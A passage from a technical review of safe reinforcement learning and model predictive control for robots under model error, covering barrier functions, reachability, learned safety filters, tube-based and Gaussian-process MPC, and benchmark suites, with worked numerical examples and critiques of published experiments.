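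In the main experiments, Vignola and colleagues also departed from the theory by drawing a new value from the model's distribution at each time step instead of following one fixed function. They compared this shortcut with fixed functions from the prior, again using 30 samples, and found no violations with either. A third version, with new functions drawn after every episode, had small violations on the cart-pole.

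### Every model or only the mean?

The first experiments trained SBSRL in simulation to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The safety cost depended on the pendulum's speed and on the cart's distance from the centre of its track. A baseline applied the same constraint only to the mean of the Gaussian process, so it treated the nominal model as exact when assessing safety. Over five repetitions, SBSRL met the constraint in every episode on both tasks and came close to the best possible reward, while the baseline violated the constraint on both tasks.

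SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration. The exploration threshold had to be tuned by hand, since the theoretical value is hard to estimate. When the threshold was too high, no policy could meet it, so exploration ended early and performance suffered.

For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues built a second version with an ensemble of five neural networks. Another network, called a critic, predicts the total future cost separately for each member of the ensemble. They state that this version is a heuristic and that their theorems do not apply to it.

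They tested SBSRL on the same kind of race car as Wendl and colleagues. The car received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a budget of 15 that allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL first trained on 25,000 transitions recorded on the real car under a safe but slow policy, then learned online for 75 episodes. The experiment had three repetitions. SBSRL earned more reward than the original policy and kept the average cost within budget throughout. A baseline that constrained only the mean of the five cost predictions had higher costs during training.

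That baseline differs from the one in the pendulum experiment because it averages over several models, much as domain randomization does. Suppose the five networks predict costs of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 32. The baseline accepts the policy because the mean is 12, while SBSRL rejects it because of the fifth prediction. The race-car result is therefore evidence for constraining every model instead of the average, while the pendulum and cart-pole results are direct evidence about the effect of ignoring model error.

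The same pattern appeared on five simulated benchmark tasks, with 25 runs each. SBSRL stayed within budget throughout learning, while the mean-critic baseline earned similar rewards but did not consistently meet the constraints. On the cart-pole, five networks were enough for safety, and a larger ensemble used less of the budget but earned slightly less reward. A stricter budget on the mean prediction might also have prevented many of the violations, but Vignola and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

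## How can a safety filter correct a controller without an exact model?

A policy trained under many plausible models can still propose an unsafe action. SOOPER's safety filter responds by handing control to a known safe policy. Many filters instead make the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system viable. Schoellig and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem, which the filter solves at every step:

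minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u, subject to the next state being viable

Here u_des is the action the policy proposes. If that action keeps the system viable, the filter passes it on unchanged. If a car's policy proposes braking at 1 m/s² when the car needs 3 m/s² to stop before a wall, the filter commands 3 m/s².

Engineers can use the same safety filter with any policy, including a neural network too complicated to analyse, because the filter doesn't depend on how the policy works. But the filter relies on a model of the system's dynamics, and if that model is wrong and the filter makes no allowance for error, it can approve an action that ends in a crash.

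### A wall and an unknown push

A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and the state may approach quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall any further. The condition concerns only the present moment, so the filter doesn't have to predict a whole run.

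Suppose a robot is h metres from a wall and drives towards it at a commanded speed u, while its surroundings add an unknown push d of at most 0.5 m/s in either direction. Then dh/dt = −(u + d), and the distance itself can serve as the barrier function. With α = 1, a designer who ignores the push gets the rule u ≤ h. A designer who allows for the worst push requires −(u + 0.5) ≥ −h, which gives u ≤ h − 0.5. If the robot always drives as fast as the rule permits, it settles at these positions:

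| True push | Nominal rule, u ≤ h | Robust rule, u ≤ h − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s towards the wall | 0.5 m past the wall | at the wall |
| None | at the wall | 0.5 m short |
| 0.5 m/s away from the wall | 0.5 m short | 1 m short |

The equation lets the robot pass through the wall. A real robot that started 1 m away would hit it after 1.1 seconds, at 0.5 m/s. The robust rule prevents the collision, but the robot stops half a metre short of the wall when there is no push.

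The robust rule makes the robot reverse at up to 0.5 m/s near the wall. If its motor could reverse at only 0.3 m/s, a steady push would eventually drive it into the wall from any distance, whatever rule it followed. A valid barrier function must therefore account for the actuators' limits too.

The size of the model error can also depend on the action. Zhou and colleagues point out that methods that overlook this can be too cautious or lose their guarantee. Suppose the wheels slip, so that the robot's own speed is up to 20% above or below the command. At the wall, the rule u ≤ h − 0.5 commands 0.5 m/s in reverse, but slip may reduce this to 0.4 m/s, so the push could still move the robot into the wall. A fixed extra margin would have to be 1 m/s to cover slip at a top speed of 5 m/s, which would limit the robot to 0.5 m/s when it is 2 m from the wall. A margin proportional to the commanded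 speed would allow 1.25 m/s at the same distance.

All these rules need a known limit on the push. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove that if the way a system moves on its own is completely unknown, no controller that sees only the present instant can guarantee zero violations. For a robot at the wall, its current position doesn't show how fast it must reverse. But a very short history can be enough. If the robot was commanded to move toward the wall at 0.3 m/s and the distance shrank at 0.7 m/s, the push was 0.4 m/s, and it will be almost the same a moment later. Their algorithm uses such comparisons to correct the last action whenever the state is near the edge of the safe region.

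The guarantee holds only if the actions can push every state variable independently, in known directions and with a strength within known bounds. A car described by its position and speed doesn't meet these conditions, because the brakes act on position only through speed.

### How much of the viable set does a filter permit?

Finding a valid barrier function is hard for a complicated system, and a simple one may rule out many safe states. For a car whose brakes can slow it by at least 4 m/s², h = distance − 3 × speed, in metres and metres per second, is a valid barrier function at speeds up to 12 m/s, because full braking keeps h from falling below zero. At 12 m/s, this function requires a distance of 36 m, although the car can stop in 18 m.

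Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the whole viable set instead. Let g(x) be the margin by which a state is currently inside the safe set. The method solves the following equation for every state at once:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }

V(x) is the smallest margin from state x onward under the best controller and the worst disturbance. The state is viable if V(x) is not negative. For the car at 12 m/s and 20 m from the wall, V is 2 m.

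The solution requires a model of the dynamics and a bound on the disturbance, and engineers usually compute it on a grid of states. With 100 values for each state variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points, and six, which is about the practical limit, need a trillion. Predictive safety filters avoid the grid by planning a backup route at every step.

Reinforcement learning can approximate V for larger systems. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, train a neural network Q(x, u, d) to estimate the worst future margin after action u and disturbance d. During training, a controller tries to keep the margin large while an adversary chooses disturbances that make it small. The filter then picks the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

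Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

where d is the adversary's reply to u, and β sets how much of the present margin must survive the next step. Designers need only a simulator to which they can apply chosen disturbances, and no equations of motion.

| Method | What designers must supply | What the filter permits | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | a valid formula and a bounded model error | often only part of the viable set | fast to run, but hard to construct for complex systems |
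| Reachability on a grid | a full model and a disturbance bound | nearly the whole viable set | up to about six state variables |
| Learned reachability | a simulator and a disturbance bound | an approximation of the viable set, without the exact method's guarantee | 36 state variables in simulation |

Oh and colleagues tested the learned filter on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, while an adversary pushed its body with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 runs with the learned filter, in 38% of runs with a filter that switched to a fallback policy only at the last moment, and in 16% with no filter. The adversary was the same network that the learned filter used to predict the push, so the experiment is better evidence for early, gradual corrections than for robustness to an unfamiliar disturbance.

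Their smaller experiment, with a pendulum, shows that passing every test run does not prove a filter's formula is valid. One baseline used a barrier formula that was not valid under the pendulum's torque limits, yet it kept the pendulum safe in all 20 runs. Each run began near the edge of the permitted region and used a worst-case disturbance calculated for that filter.

### Barriers on a learned model

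When no simulator is accurate enough, the model in the barrier condition has to come from data. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, fit an ensemble of neural networks to a million recorded transitions before any online training begins. Each network predicts the change in the state as

f(x) + g(x) u, with noise of standard deviation σ(x)

This model is control-affine, like that of Zhou and colleagues. The filter averages f, g and σ over the networks and requires

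h( x + f(x) + g(x) u − p σ(x) ) ≥ (1 − α) h(x) − ε

The number p sets the width of the safety margin. The slack ε lets the filter return an action even when none satisfies the barrier condition, and a large penalty kε² keeps the slack small. Another network learns to imitate past corrections, so the filter has less to correct over time.

Three details weaken the link between this formula and safety. First, the margin accounts for the noise that each network predicts (aleatoric uncertainty) but not for disagreement between the networks (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose three networks predict braking of 4.6, 5.8 and 6.9 m/s², each with noise of 0.2. With p = 2, the filter allows for values between about 5.4 and 6.2, which excludes two of the three predictions.

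The correct sign for the margin also depends on the constraint. Subtracting p σ from the predicted state is cautious for a distance that must stay above zero, but it makes a speed that must stay below a limit look safer than it is. Finally, Narava and colleagues state that the slack is zero whenever a safe action exists, but a purely squared penalty does not ensure this. If safety requires a correction of 1 and k is 1,000, the optimal solution is a correction of 0.999 and a slack of 0.001, a tiny violation that still rules out an exact guarantee.

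Narava and colleagues compared CAPSULE with three constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, on three simulated walking and running robots with speed limits. They set the baselines' cost limits to zero and ran each experiment five times, for a million online steps. CAPSULE had fewer violations than the baselines on all three robots, with broadly comparable reward. A Lagrangian version of another standard algorithm had the highest reward on two of the robots but broke the speed limit far more often.

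These counts come from evaluation episodes after each training update, so they do not measure safety during exploration. The experiments also did not test CAPSULE without the margin pσ. The results do not show whether CAPSULE's advantage comes from the filter, the million recorded transitions or the margin.

### Learning the filter and the model together

Dyna-SAuR, the algorithm by Eisele and colleagues, does use disagreement between networks, and it needs no barrier formula. Designers supply a definition of failure and some initial data. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

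1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on the data so far, and mark as certain the states and actions where epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold.
2. Train a filter entirely inside this model. It earns 1 point for each step that is both safe and certain. A failure or a step into the uncertain region costs 100 points and ends the run.
3. Test the filter in the model against the current policy and against random actions. Keep training it until the average run stops getting longer.
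4. Train a new control policy with the filter in place, using model predictions and 40,000 interactions with the real system. The policy loses reward whenever the filter has to change its action, and a larger change costs more.
5. Add the new data and return to step 1. The certain region grows, so the next filter can permit more.

In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a flat boundary. For a cart whose motor can apply a force between −1 and 1, it might permit only forces of at least 0.5. A proposed force of −0.3 would become 0.5. Training also penalises restrictive boundaries, because otherwise a filter could score well by permitting almost nothing.

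With a discount factor of 0.99, if the filter predicts a score of 50 and the prediction is correct, the expected time to failure is at least 138 steps. Entering the uncertain region also counts as a failure in this calculation.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. A cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track, and a two-legged walker had to move forward without falling or jumping too high. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, with an earlier method that learns a filter by interacting with the system, and with Infoprop-Dyna, which uses a similar uncertainty-aware model but has no safety mechanism.

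| | Cart-pole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 17 |
| Initial interactions | 30,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Failures in training | at most one per seed | at least 100 times fewer than any baseline |
| Return | highest of the safe methods | about equal to PPO-Lagrangian |

The reduction by a factor of at least 100 also held on the cart-pole. Infoprop-Dyna achieved a higher reward than any of the safe methods on both tasks.

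The failure counts exclude the initial data. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without any safety constraint, using a stabilising controller but adding noise to its actions and replacing every second action with a random one. They gave the baselines the same number of interactions before counting failures, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the procedure did not ensure safety during the initial data collection. On a real robot that takes 50 actions a second, collecting four million interactions would take about 22 hours. Logged data from an existing controller could replace them if it covers enough different actions.

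Each later round added data equal to only 1% of the walker's initial data. The certain region grew less on the walker than on the cart-pole, and the return soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider the method limited in its ability to expand this region in systems with many state variables.

They also checked whether the models were accurate in the regions marked as certain. In one cart-pole training run, they compared the first five models with the simulator at thousands of states. Every one-step error inside the certain region was below 0.01. The accurate region was considerably larger than the certain one, so the filter was stricter than the model's accuracy required. This is encouraging, but the check covered only single-step predictions on the simpler task. The experiments also did not include a filter that trusted the learned model everywhere, so they don't show how many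 failures were prevented by avoiding uncertain regions.

### Do filters make policies timid?

Infoprop-Dyna's higher return is consistent with a common objection that filters achieve safety by making policies overly cautious and hard to train. A policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep proposing forbidden actions, making the machine jerk back and forth between the proposed and corrected actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a related problem, action aliasing.

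Several unsafe proposals can lead to the same corrected action and therefore the same reward. For example, the robust rule reduces proposals of both 0.8 m/s and 5 m/s to 0.5 m/s when the robot is one metre from the wall, so the learner can't tell from the reward that 0.8 m/s was closer to being acceptable. Dyna-SAuR makes this difference visible in the reward by penalizing large corrections.

A theorem answers part of the objection. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that training under a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run. A perfect filter φ has two properties in every viable state. Whatever the policy proposes, φ returns an action that keeps the system viable, and it leaves every such action unchanged. The actions that can reach the machine are then exactly the safe ones, so

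max over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[V(next state)] } = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + γ E[V(next state)] }

The left side defines the best achievable return when every action goes through the filter, and the right side defines the best return among policies that never fail. The two equations have the same unique solution, so a policy within ε of the best in the filtered problem is also within ε of the best safe policy. Engineers must keep the same filter in place after training.

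The theorem compares the filtered policy only with policies that never fail. An unfiltered policy may still get a higher return by taking risks, so Infoprop-Dyna's higher return does not contradict the theorem. The gap between the two returns also does not measure how much Dyna-SAuR lost through an overly strict filter, because some of the gap may come from behaviour that the safety limits forbid.

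The proof also requires a filter that identifies the entire viable set and the actions that are certain to keep the system in it. The filter must not change over time, training must start from viable states, and the learning algorithm must converge on the filtered problem. The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes, so action aliasing can still slow learning.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of safe reinforcement learning problems. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and approved the action if the car could then stop. Across five repetitions, this filter allowed no violations during training, and the final policies earned at least as much reward as those from two unfiltered baselines. On a task that rewarded fast driving near a wall, the car also learned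 faster, plausibly because it spent less time on unsafe actions. A second filter, which used only a learned value function, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with the baselines.

The count of zero violations covers only the training of the driving policy. The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that the filter's fallback policy had already trained for two million steps, while the comparison counted violations over 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The experiment also used a simulated car, with no sim-to-real gap, so it did not test what happens when the filter's forecasts are wrong.

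Uncertainty breaks the equality in the proof. A filter that has to stay safe under every plausible model permits fewer actions, so the maximum on the left covers only part of the safe set. The best filtered return can then be lower than the best safe return, and further training cannot make up the difference. Suppose the robot gets more reward the closer it works to the wall, and there is actually no push. Under the rule u ≤ h − 0.5, it will stop half a metre short. If measurements show that the push is at most 0.1 m/s, the rule becomes u ≤ h − 0.1 and the robot will stop only 10 cm short.

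Sometimes the model is too uncertain for the controller to reach the goal. At the start of the cart-pole experiment, the goal lay far outside the region where Dyna-SAuR's model was certain, and the return rose only gradually as new data extended that region.

If the filter's model is too optimistic, the system loses safety instead. The perfect filter in the theorem intervenes only when the next action would make failure unavoidable. The last-moment filter followed the same rule, but it kept the four-legged robot safe in only 38% of runs. Oh and colleagues attribute that result to errors in the learned approximation, which late intervention made worse. A barrier that slows the machine earlier gives up some performance even when the model is exact, but it leaves time to correct an error.

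## How does predictive control leave room for model error?

A barrier condition covers only the next step, so engineers must build everything they know about later steps into the barrier formula. Model predictive control (MPC) works out the later steps during operation instead. As Brunke and colleagues describe it, the controller solves an optimisation problem at every time step. It uses a model to find the sequence of actions with the best predicted result over a fixed number of steps, subject to the limits on states and actions. It then applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again.

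Replanning alone doesn't make a nominal controller safe. Suppose a cart does more useful work the closer it gets to a wall at x = 1, and moves according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.1

A nominal controller plans as if the disturbance w were zero, so its best plan takes the cart to exactly 1 and holds it there. Any positive disturbance then pushes the cart over the limit, by up to 0.1. The controller measures the violation and plans a way back, but the cart has already hit the wall. If disturbances are positive half the time, the cart crosses the limit in about half of all steps.

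### Margins and tubes

Predictive control usually leaves room for model error through constraint tightening, which means planning with stricter limits than the real ones. The margin depends on how far the cart can drift from its plan. If the plan is a fixed list of actions (an open-loop plan), the disturbances add up, and the cart can be 0.1 away from the plan after one step, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three.

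These margins soon use up all the available space. If the cart also has to stay above −1, a ten-step plan must end at exactly 0, and no eleven-step plan satisfies the tightened limits. The controller would report that the problem is infeasible, although the cart is easy to control.

The plan is too pessimistic because it ignores the corrections that the controller will make later. Let z(t) be the planned position and v(t) the planned action, and suppose the controller applies

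u(t) = v(t) − (x(t) − z(t))

Subtracting the plan, z(t+1) = z(t) + v(t), from the true motion leaves

x(t+1) − z(t+1) = w(t)

Each disturbance now affects the cart for only one step before feedback cancels it.

| Step | Margin, open-loop plan | Highest planned x | Margin with feedback | Highest planned x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
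| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Control engineers call the band around the planned path a tube, and this method tube-based MPC. The plan must leave some of the actuator's range for corrections. If the motor can move the cart by at most 0.5 per step, the plan may use only 0.4, because feedback may need the other 0.1. The tube is sized for the assumed bound on disturbances, so if they can actually reach 0.15, the cart can still cross the limit by 0.05.

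### Where a plan has to end

A plan can satisfy every limit and still end in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. Designers therefore require the plan to end in a terminal safe set, where a simple, known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car approaching a wall, this set could be all states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall.

Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s, 30 m from the wall. It plans four steps of one second each and assumes braking of 4 m/s². It can drive on for one second and then brake for three, which takes 12 + 18 = 30 m. After the first second, it is 18 m from the wall and needs a new four-step plan. It already has one, because it can brake for three seconds as planned and then stand still for one.

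At every later step, the controller can again form a valid plan by dropping the action just taken and adding one from the terminal controller. A controller that starts with a feasible plan therefore always has one, a property called recursive feasibility. With disturbances, the old plan has to include its tube, and the terminal controller must keep the system in the terminal set under every disturbance within the bound.

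### Carrying a Gaussian process forward

A learned model's error varies with the state and action, so *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) computes the tube from a Gaussian process. It splits the dynamics into a known prior model and an error that the Gaussian process learns.

The calculation starts from the measured state. For each planned action it produces an ellipsoid that should contain the next state, then uses that ellipsoid as the starting point for the following step. To move an ellipsoid forward, the method transforms it with a linear approximation of the prior model and then enlarges it to cover an error in each state variable of up to

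βσ + L₁ l²/2 + L₂ l

The first term is the usual Gaussian process error band at the centre of the ellipsoid. The other two terms cover states away from the centre, and l is the distance from the centre to the farthest state in the ellipsoid. L₁ bounds how fast the slope of the prior model changes, and L₂ bounds how fast the unknown error changes. Every ellipsoid must fit inside the limits, and the last one must also fit inside the terminal set. The plan can include feedback, which shrinks the ellipsoids just as it narrowed the cart's tube.

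Without further assumptions, Koller and colleagues could not show that a new plan always exists, so their controller keeps the last feasible plan as a fallback. If the solver finds no new plan, the controller carries out the rest of the old one and then switches to the terminal controller. They prove that, with this fallback, a system that starts in the terminal set stays within its limits at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound doesn't fall as the run gets longer, because β makes the error band valid for all states and actions at once.

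The proof requires a bound on the norm of the unknown error, and a terminal set and controller that are safe for the true system. It also assumes that the system has no random disturbances. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the longer version of the paper, explains that such a terminal set is hard to design when there are random disturbances. It also offers an alternative calculation that replaces L₂, a limit on an unknown function, with limits on known functions that engineers can compute.

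In simulation, Koller and colleagues used the method to explore the dynamics of a pendulum. They set β = 2, a rule of thumb, so the theorem does not cover the controller they tested. They tried plans of one to five steps. With one step, the pendulum could move only slightly outside the terminal set, so the method gathered little information. Four-step plans gathered the most. With five steps, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was initially so large that the method explored too cautiously. The experiment did not measure how many failures the ellipsoids prevented.

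### A faster method with weaker guarantees

Strict ellipsoids tend to be very conservative and slow to compute. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, choose cheaper approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees". They treat each predicted state as Gaussian and carry forward only its mean and variance. For one state variable and a fixed list of actions, the calculation is

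mean(t+1) = m( mean(t), u(t) )

variance(t+1) = a² variance(t) + σ² + s²

Here m is the prior model plus the learned correction, a is the slope of m, and σ and s are the standard deviations of the Gaussian process and the noise. The controller then keeps the mean at a distance from each limit. If the predictions are correct, a distance of two standard deviations allows a 2.3% probability of violation per step.

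The predicted uncertainty may be inaccurate, partly because a Gaussian that passes through a nonlinear model is no longer Gaussian. Adding the variances also assumes that the model's errors at successive steps are independent. In their review of the field, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) warn that neglecting correlations between these errors can severely distort the predicted uncertainty.

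Suppose the cart's model error at each step has a standard deviation of 0.1. After three steps, the formula gives a total standard deviation of 0.17 and a margin of 0.35. But the Gaussian process describes one fixed function, so its errors at neighbouring states are similar. If the error is identical at all three steps, the true standard deviation is 0.3, and the cart crosses the limit with a probability of 12% rather than 2.3%.

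### A race between a nominal and a cautious controller

Hewing and colleagues tested their method on a real miniature race car that needed a new command every 20 milliseconds. The controller planned 30 steps ahead and had to keep the car on the track. The nominal version used a poorly tuned physics model and no margin. The cautious version added a Gaussian process trained on 325 data points from the nominal runs. Each version drove 20 laps.

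| | Nominal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step model error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Average computing time | 18.2 ms | 17.2 ms |
| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The nominal car drove erratically and had several small collisions with the edge of the track. It reached higher top speeds but often had trouble braking for slow corners. It also had to change its plans drastically more often, which is the main reason so many of them were late. The cautious car drove much more consistently. Hewing and colleagues do not report collision counts for either controller.

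The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from caution, because the cautious controller also had a model with less than half the error. Testing a controller with the improved model and no margin would have separated the two effects. The margin was also modest, at one standard deviation. Even if the predictions were correct, a car whose planned path reached the tightened limit would cross a straight track edge with a probability of about 16%. To save time and avoid excessive caution, Hewing and colleagues applied the margin to only the first 20 steps and planned without feedback corrections.

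Their simulation of an underwater vehicle gives somewhat more direct evidence for the margin. The vehicle had to change its pitch angle without falling more than 10° below the target. The Gaussian process began with no real data, so at first it mainly contributed a wide margin. A linear controller that ignored model error violated the limit during both pitch changes, while the cautious controller kept to it better. But the cautious controller also kept learning during the run, so its improved model may account for some of the difference.

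### A backup plan for any learning controller

Koller and colleagues also tried planning two paths at once, one for performance and one leading back to safety, with the same first action. This improved exploration. A predictive safety filter takes the separation further by leaving performance entirely to another controller, such as a reinforcement learning policy. Schoellig and colleagues write it as the usual search for the smallest change to the proposed action u_des, but over a whole plan:

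minimise ‖u(0) − u_des‖² over u(0), …, u(T−1)

subject to all predicted states and actions meeting the limits, and x(T) being in the terminal set

The machine applies u(0) and carries out the rest of the plan only if the filter later fails to find a new plan. The terminal set can be small and simple because planning extends the region in which the filter can operate.

Suppose the policy proposes holding 12 m/s for another second when the car is 25 m from the wall. A filter that assumes braking of 4 m/s² calculates that the car would need 30 m to stop, so it commands braking of 1.5 m/s² for that second instead. A filter that assumes the nominal 6 m/s² calculates a distance of 24 m and approves the proposal. If true braking is 5 m/s², the car has 13 m left after that second but needs 14.4 m to stop, so every plan ends in a crash. A predictive filter therefore needs the same margins as a predictive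 controller.

The filter has to solve this problem at every step. With a linear model and linear constraints, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. A nonlinear model makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may fail to find a plan that exists or take too long to find it. A filter that simulates one fixed fallback policy, like the one Oh and colleagues tested on a simulated car, avoids this search, but it rejects actions that would be safe only if followed by a different plan.

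### UPSi: a predictive filter for neural networks

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, present UPSi, a predictive filter for ensembles of neural networks. It keeps every plan within the region where the networks agree. For one state variable, its measure of certainty is

G = noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions)

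G is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when they don't. If three networks predict braking of 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 m/s², each with noise of 0.2, G is 0.86. If they predict 4.6, 5.8 and 6.9 m/s², G is 0.04. UPSi averages G over the state variables and rejects plans whose average falls below a threshold, which was 0.7 or 0.9 in the experiments.

Inside the certain region, UPSi treats the average prediction as correct and builds its tube only from the noise and an allowance for the error of linearising the model. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that this tube contains every state the system can reach, provided that the networks are unbiased in the certain region and do not underestimate the noise there. The noise must also be bounded, and the designer must know limits on how sharply the dynamics and the noise change. In a simulated cart-pole test where these limits were known, the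 tube contained all 100,000 runs.

The terminal set starts as a region in which an initial controller is safe. It grows during training because any state with a safe plan back to the set can be added.

Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that the version they combined with reinforcement learning leaves out much of this. It omits the linearisation allowance and feedback corrections, and checks certainty only along the centre of the tube. It also adds variances instead of widths. For the cart, this would give margins of 0.1, 0.14 and 0.17 instead of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so three full disturbances in the same direction would push it out of the tube. On the drone task, they set the tube to cover only 40% of the predicted distribution. The terminal set is a simple shape fitted around states with successful plans, and may include states without one.

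They compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier predictive filter that also uses an ensemble but can plan through uncertain regions. Each method had eight training runs on each of three simulated tasks. UPSi had fewer safety violations than XMPSC, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and earned about as much reward as the same learning algorithm without a filter. Ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest training run:

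| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Training steps without a feasible plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a feasible plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Computing time per action, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |
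| Computing time per action, XMPSC | 0.25–0.96 s | 0.41–9.1 s | 4.7–37 s |

UPSi intervened more often than XMPSC and still found a plan more often. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute UPSi's advantage on the larger tasks to the certainty requirement. That is plausible, but the two filters also differ in other ways, and the experiments did not test UPSi without this requirement.

When UPSi finds no plan, it follows the last one it found, as in the method of Koller and colleagues. If that plan runs out, UPSi applies the policy's action unchecked, because the initial controller may not be safe throughout the enlarged terminal set. Steps where UPSi found no plan were rare, but a long series of them would leave the machine unprotected.

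Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. On the pendulum, UPSi could update its command up to 25 times a second, but on the drone it took at least ten seconds to compute one action. A simulator can pause while UPSi computes, but a real drone would keep moving.

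## Which baselines and test systems make a fair comparison?

Hewing and colleagues could not separate the effect of caution from that of a better model in their race, and many comparisons in this field have a similar flaw. The choice of machine, the changes researchers make to it and the choice of baseline controller can each hide or exaggerate the harm from ignoring model error.

### What each test system can reveal

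A pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and speed, so researchers can compute the true viable set on a grid and check a controller's safe region against it state by state. Success on a pendulum doesn't establish that the method will work on a system with twenty variables.

The cart-pole has four state variables. To move an upright pole to the right, the cart must first move left so that the pole leans right. Near the left end of the track there may be no room to do this, so the task tests whether a controller avoids states that are safe but not viable, meaning that the system has not yet failed but no control action can prevent it from failing later.

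A quadrotor that can only move up and down is a linear system, so the theorems about the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) apply to it. Its upward acceleration is T/m − g, where T is the thrust, m the mass and g gravity. If the designers assume a mass of 1 kg but the quadrotor weighs 1.25 kg, it will accelerate downwards at almost 2 m/s² under the thrust they calculate for hovering. A quadrotor that can also move sideways has six state variables. It moves sideways by tilting, which reduces its lift and makes the dynamics nonlinear.

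Simulated walkers, such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, add contact with the ground. The forces on a foot start and stop abruptly, and a small timing error can end in a fall. Walkers show whether a method scales to larger systems, but nobody can compute their exact viable set, and a fall is hard to trace to a particular model error.

In navigation tasks, a point-like robot or a small car drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. These robots don't fall over and their motion is simple, so much of the difficulty comes from where the hazards are. A policy can fail for reasons that have little to do with a wrong mass or friction value in the model.

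### What the benchmark suites change

Benchmark suites combine such systems with safety limits and ways to disturb them. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a cart-pole and two quadrotors, one that moves only vertically and one that can also move sideways. Users set limits on states and actions, which the simulator checks at every step. They can randomise the starting state, the masses, the pole length and the quadrotor's moment of inertia. They can also add noise or sudden jolts to measurements and actions, and apply outside forces such as wind, but the options listed do not include delays.

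The suite can also give a controller the nominal model's equations with parameters that differ from those of the simulated machine. Researchers can therefore give the same wrong model to a controller that ignores uncertainty and to one that accounts for it.

Safety Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a constrained MDP, with costs and a budget. According to the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, its predecessor, Safety Gym, varied the starting state but not the physical parameters. For this reason, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that safe-control-gym may suit research on transfer to real robots better than Safety Gym.

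The type of safety constraint also affects which method performs best. Brunke and colleagues rank a limit on expected cost as the weakest of three levels of safety, below chance constraints and constraints that must always hold. A method built to guarantee safety at every step may earn less reward on a task that only limits expected cost, because it meets a stricter standard than the task requires.

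Google's Real-World RL suite includes larger machines, such as a humanoid, and sets limits on their states. It can change physical parameters, corrupt measurements, actions and rewards, and add delays. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) covers the widest range, with more than 60 basic tasks in eleven sets, including some for safe reinforcement learning. Users attach "disruptors" to a task and choose their type and frequency, though not every task supports every type.

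### One wrong model, several controllers

Yuan and colleagues used their suite to compare controllers from control theory and reinforcement learning. They gave two of them, an LQR and GP-MPC, a model with parameters overestimated by 150%. The LQR treated this model as exact. GP-MPC is a version of the cautious Gaussian process controller that Hewing and colleagues used for racing.

In a test without safety limits, GP-MPC and the agnostic LQR both stabilised the cart-pole and followed a circular path with the quadrotor, even though the LQR's model was badly wrong. After learning, GP-MPC moved the cart-pole almost exactly as an LQR with the correct parameters did.

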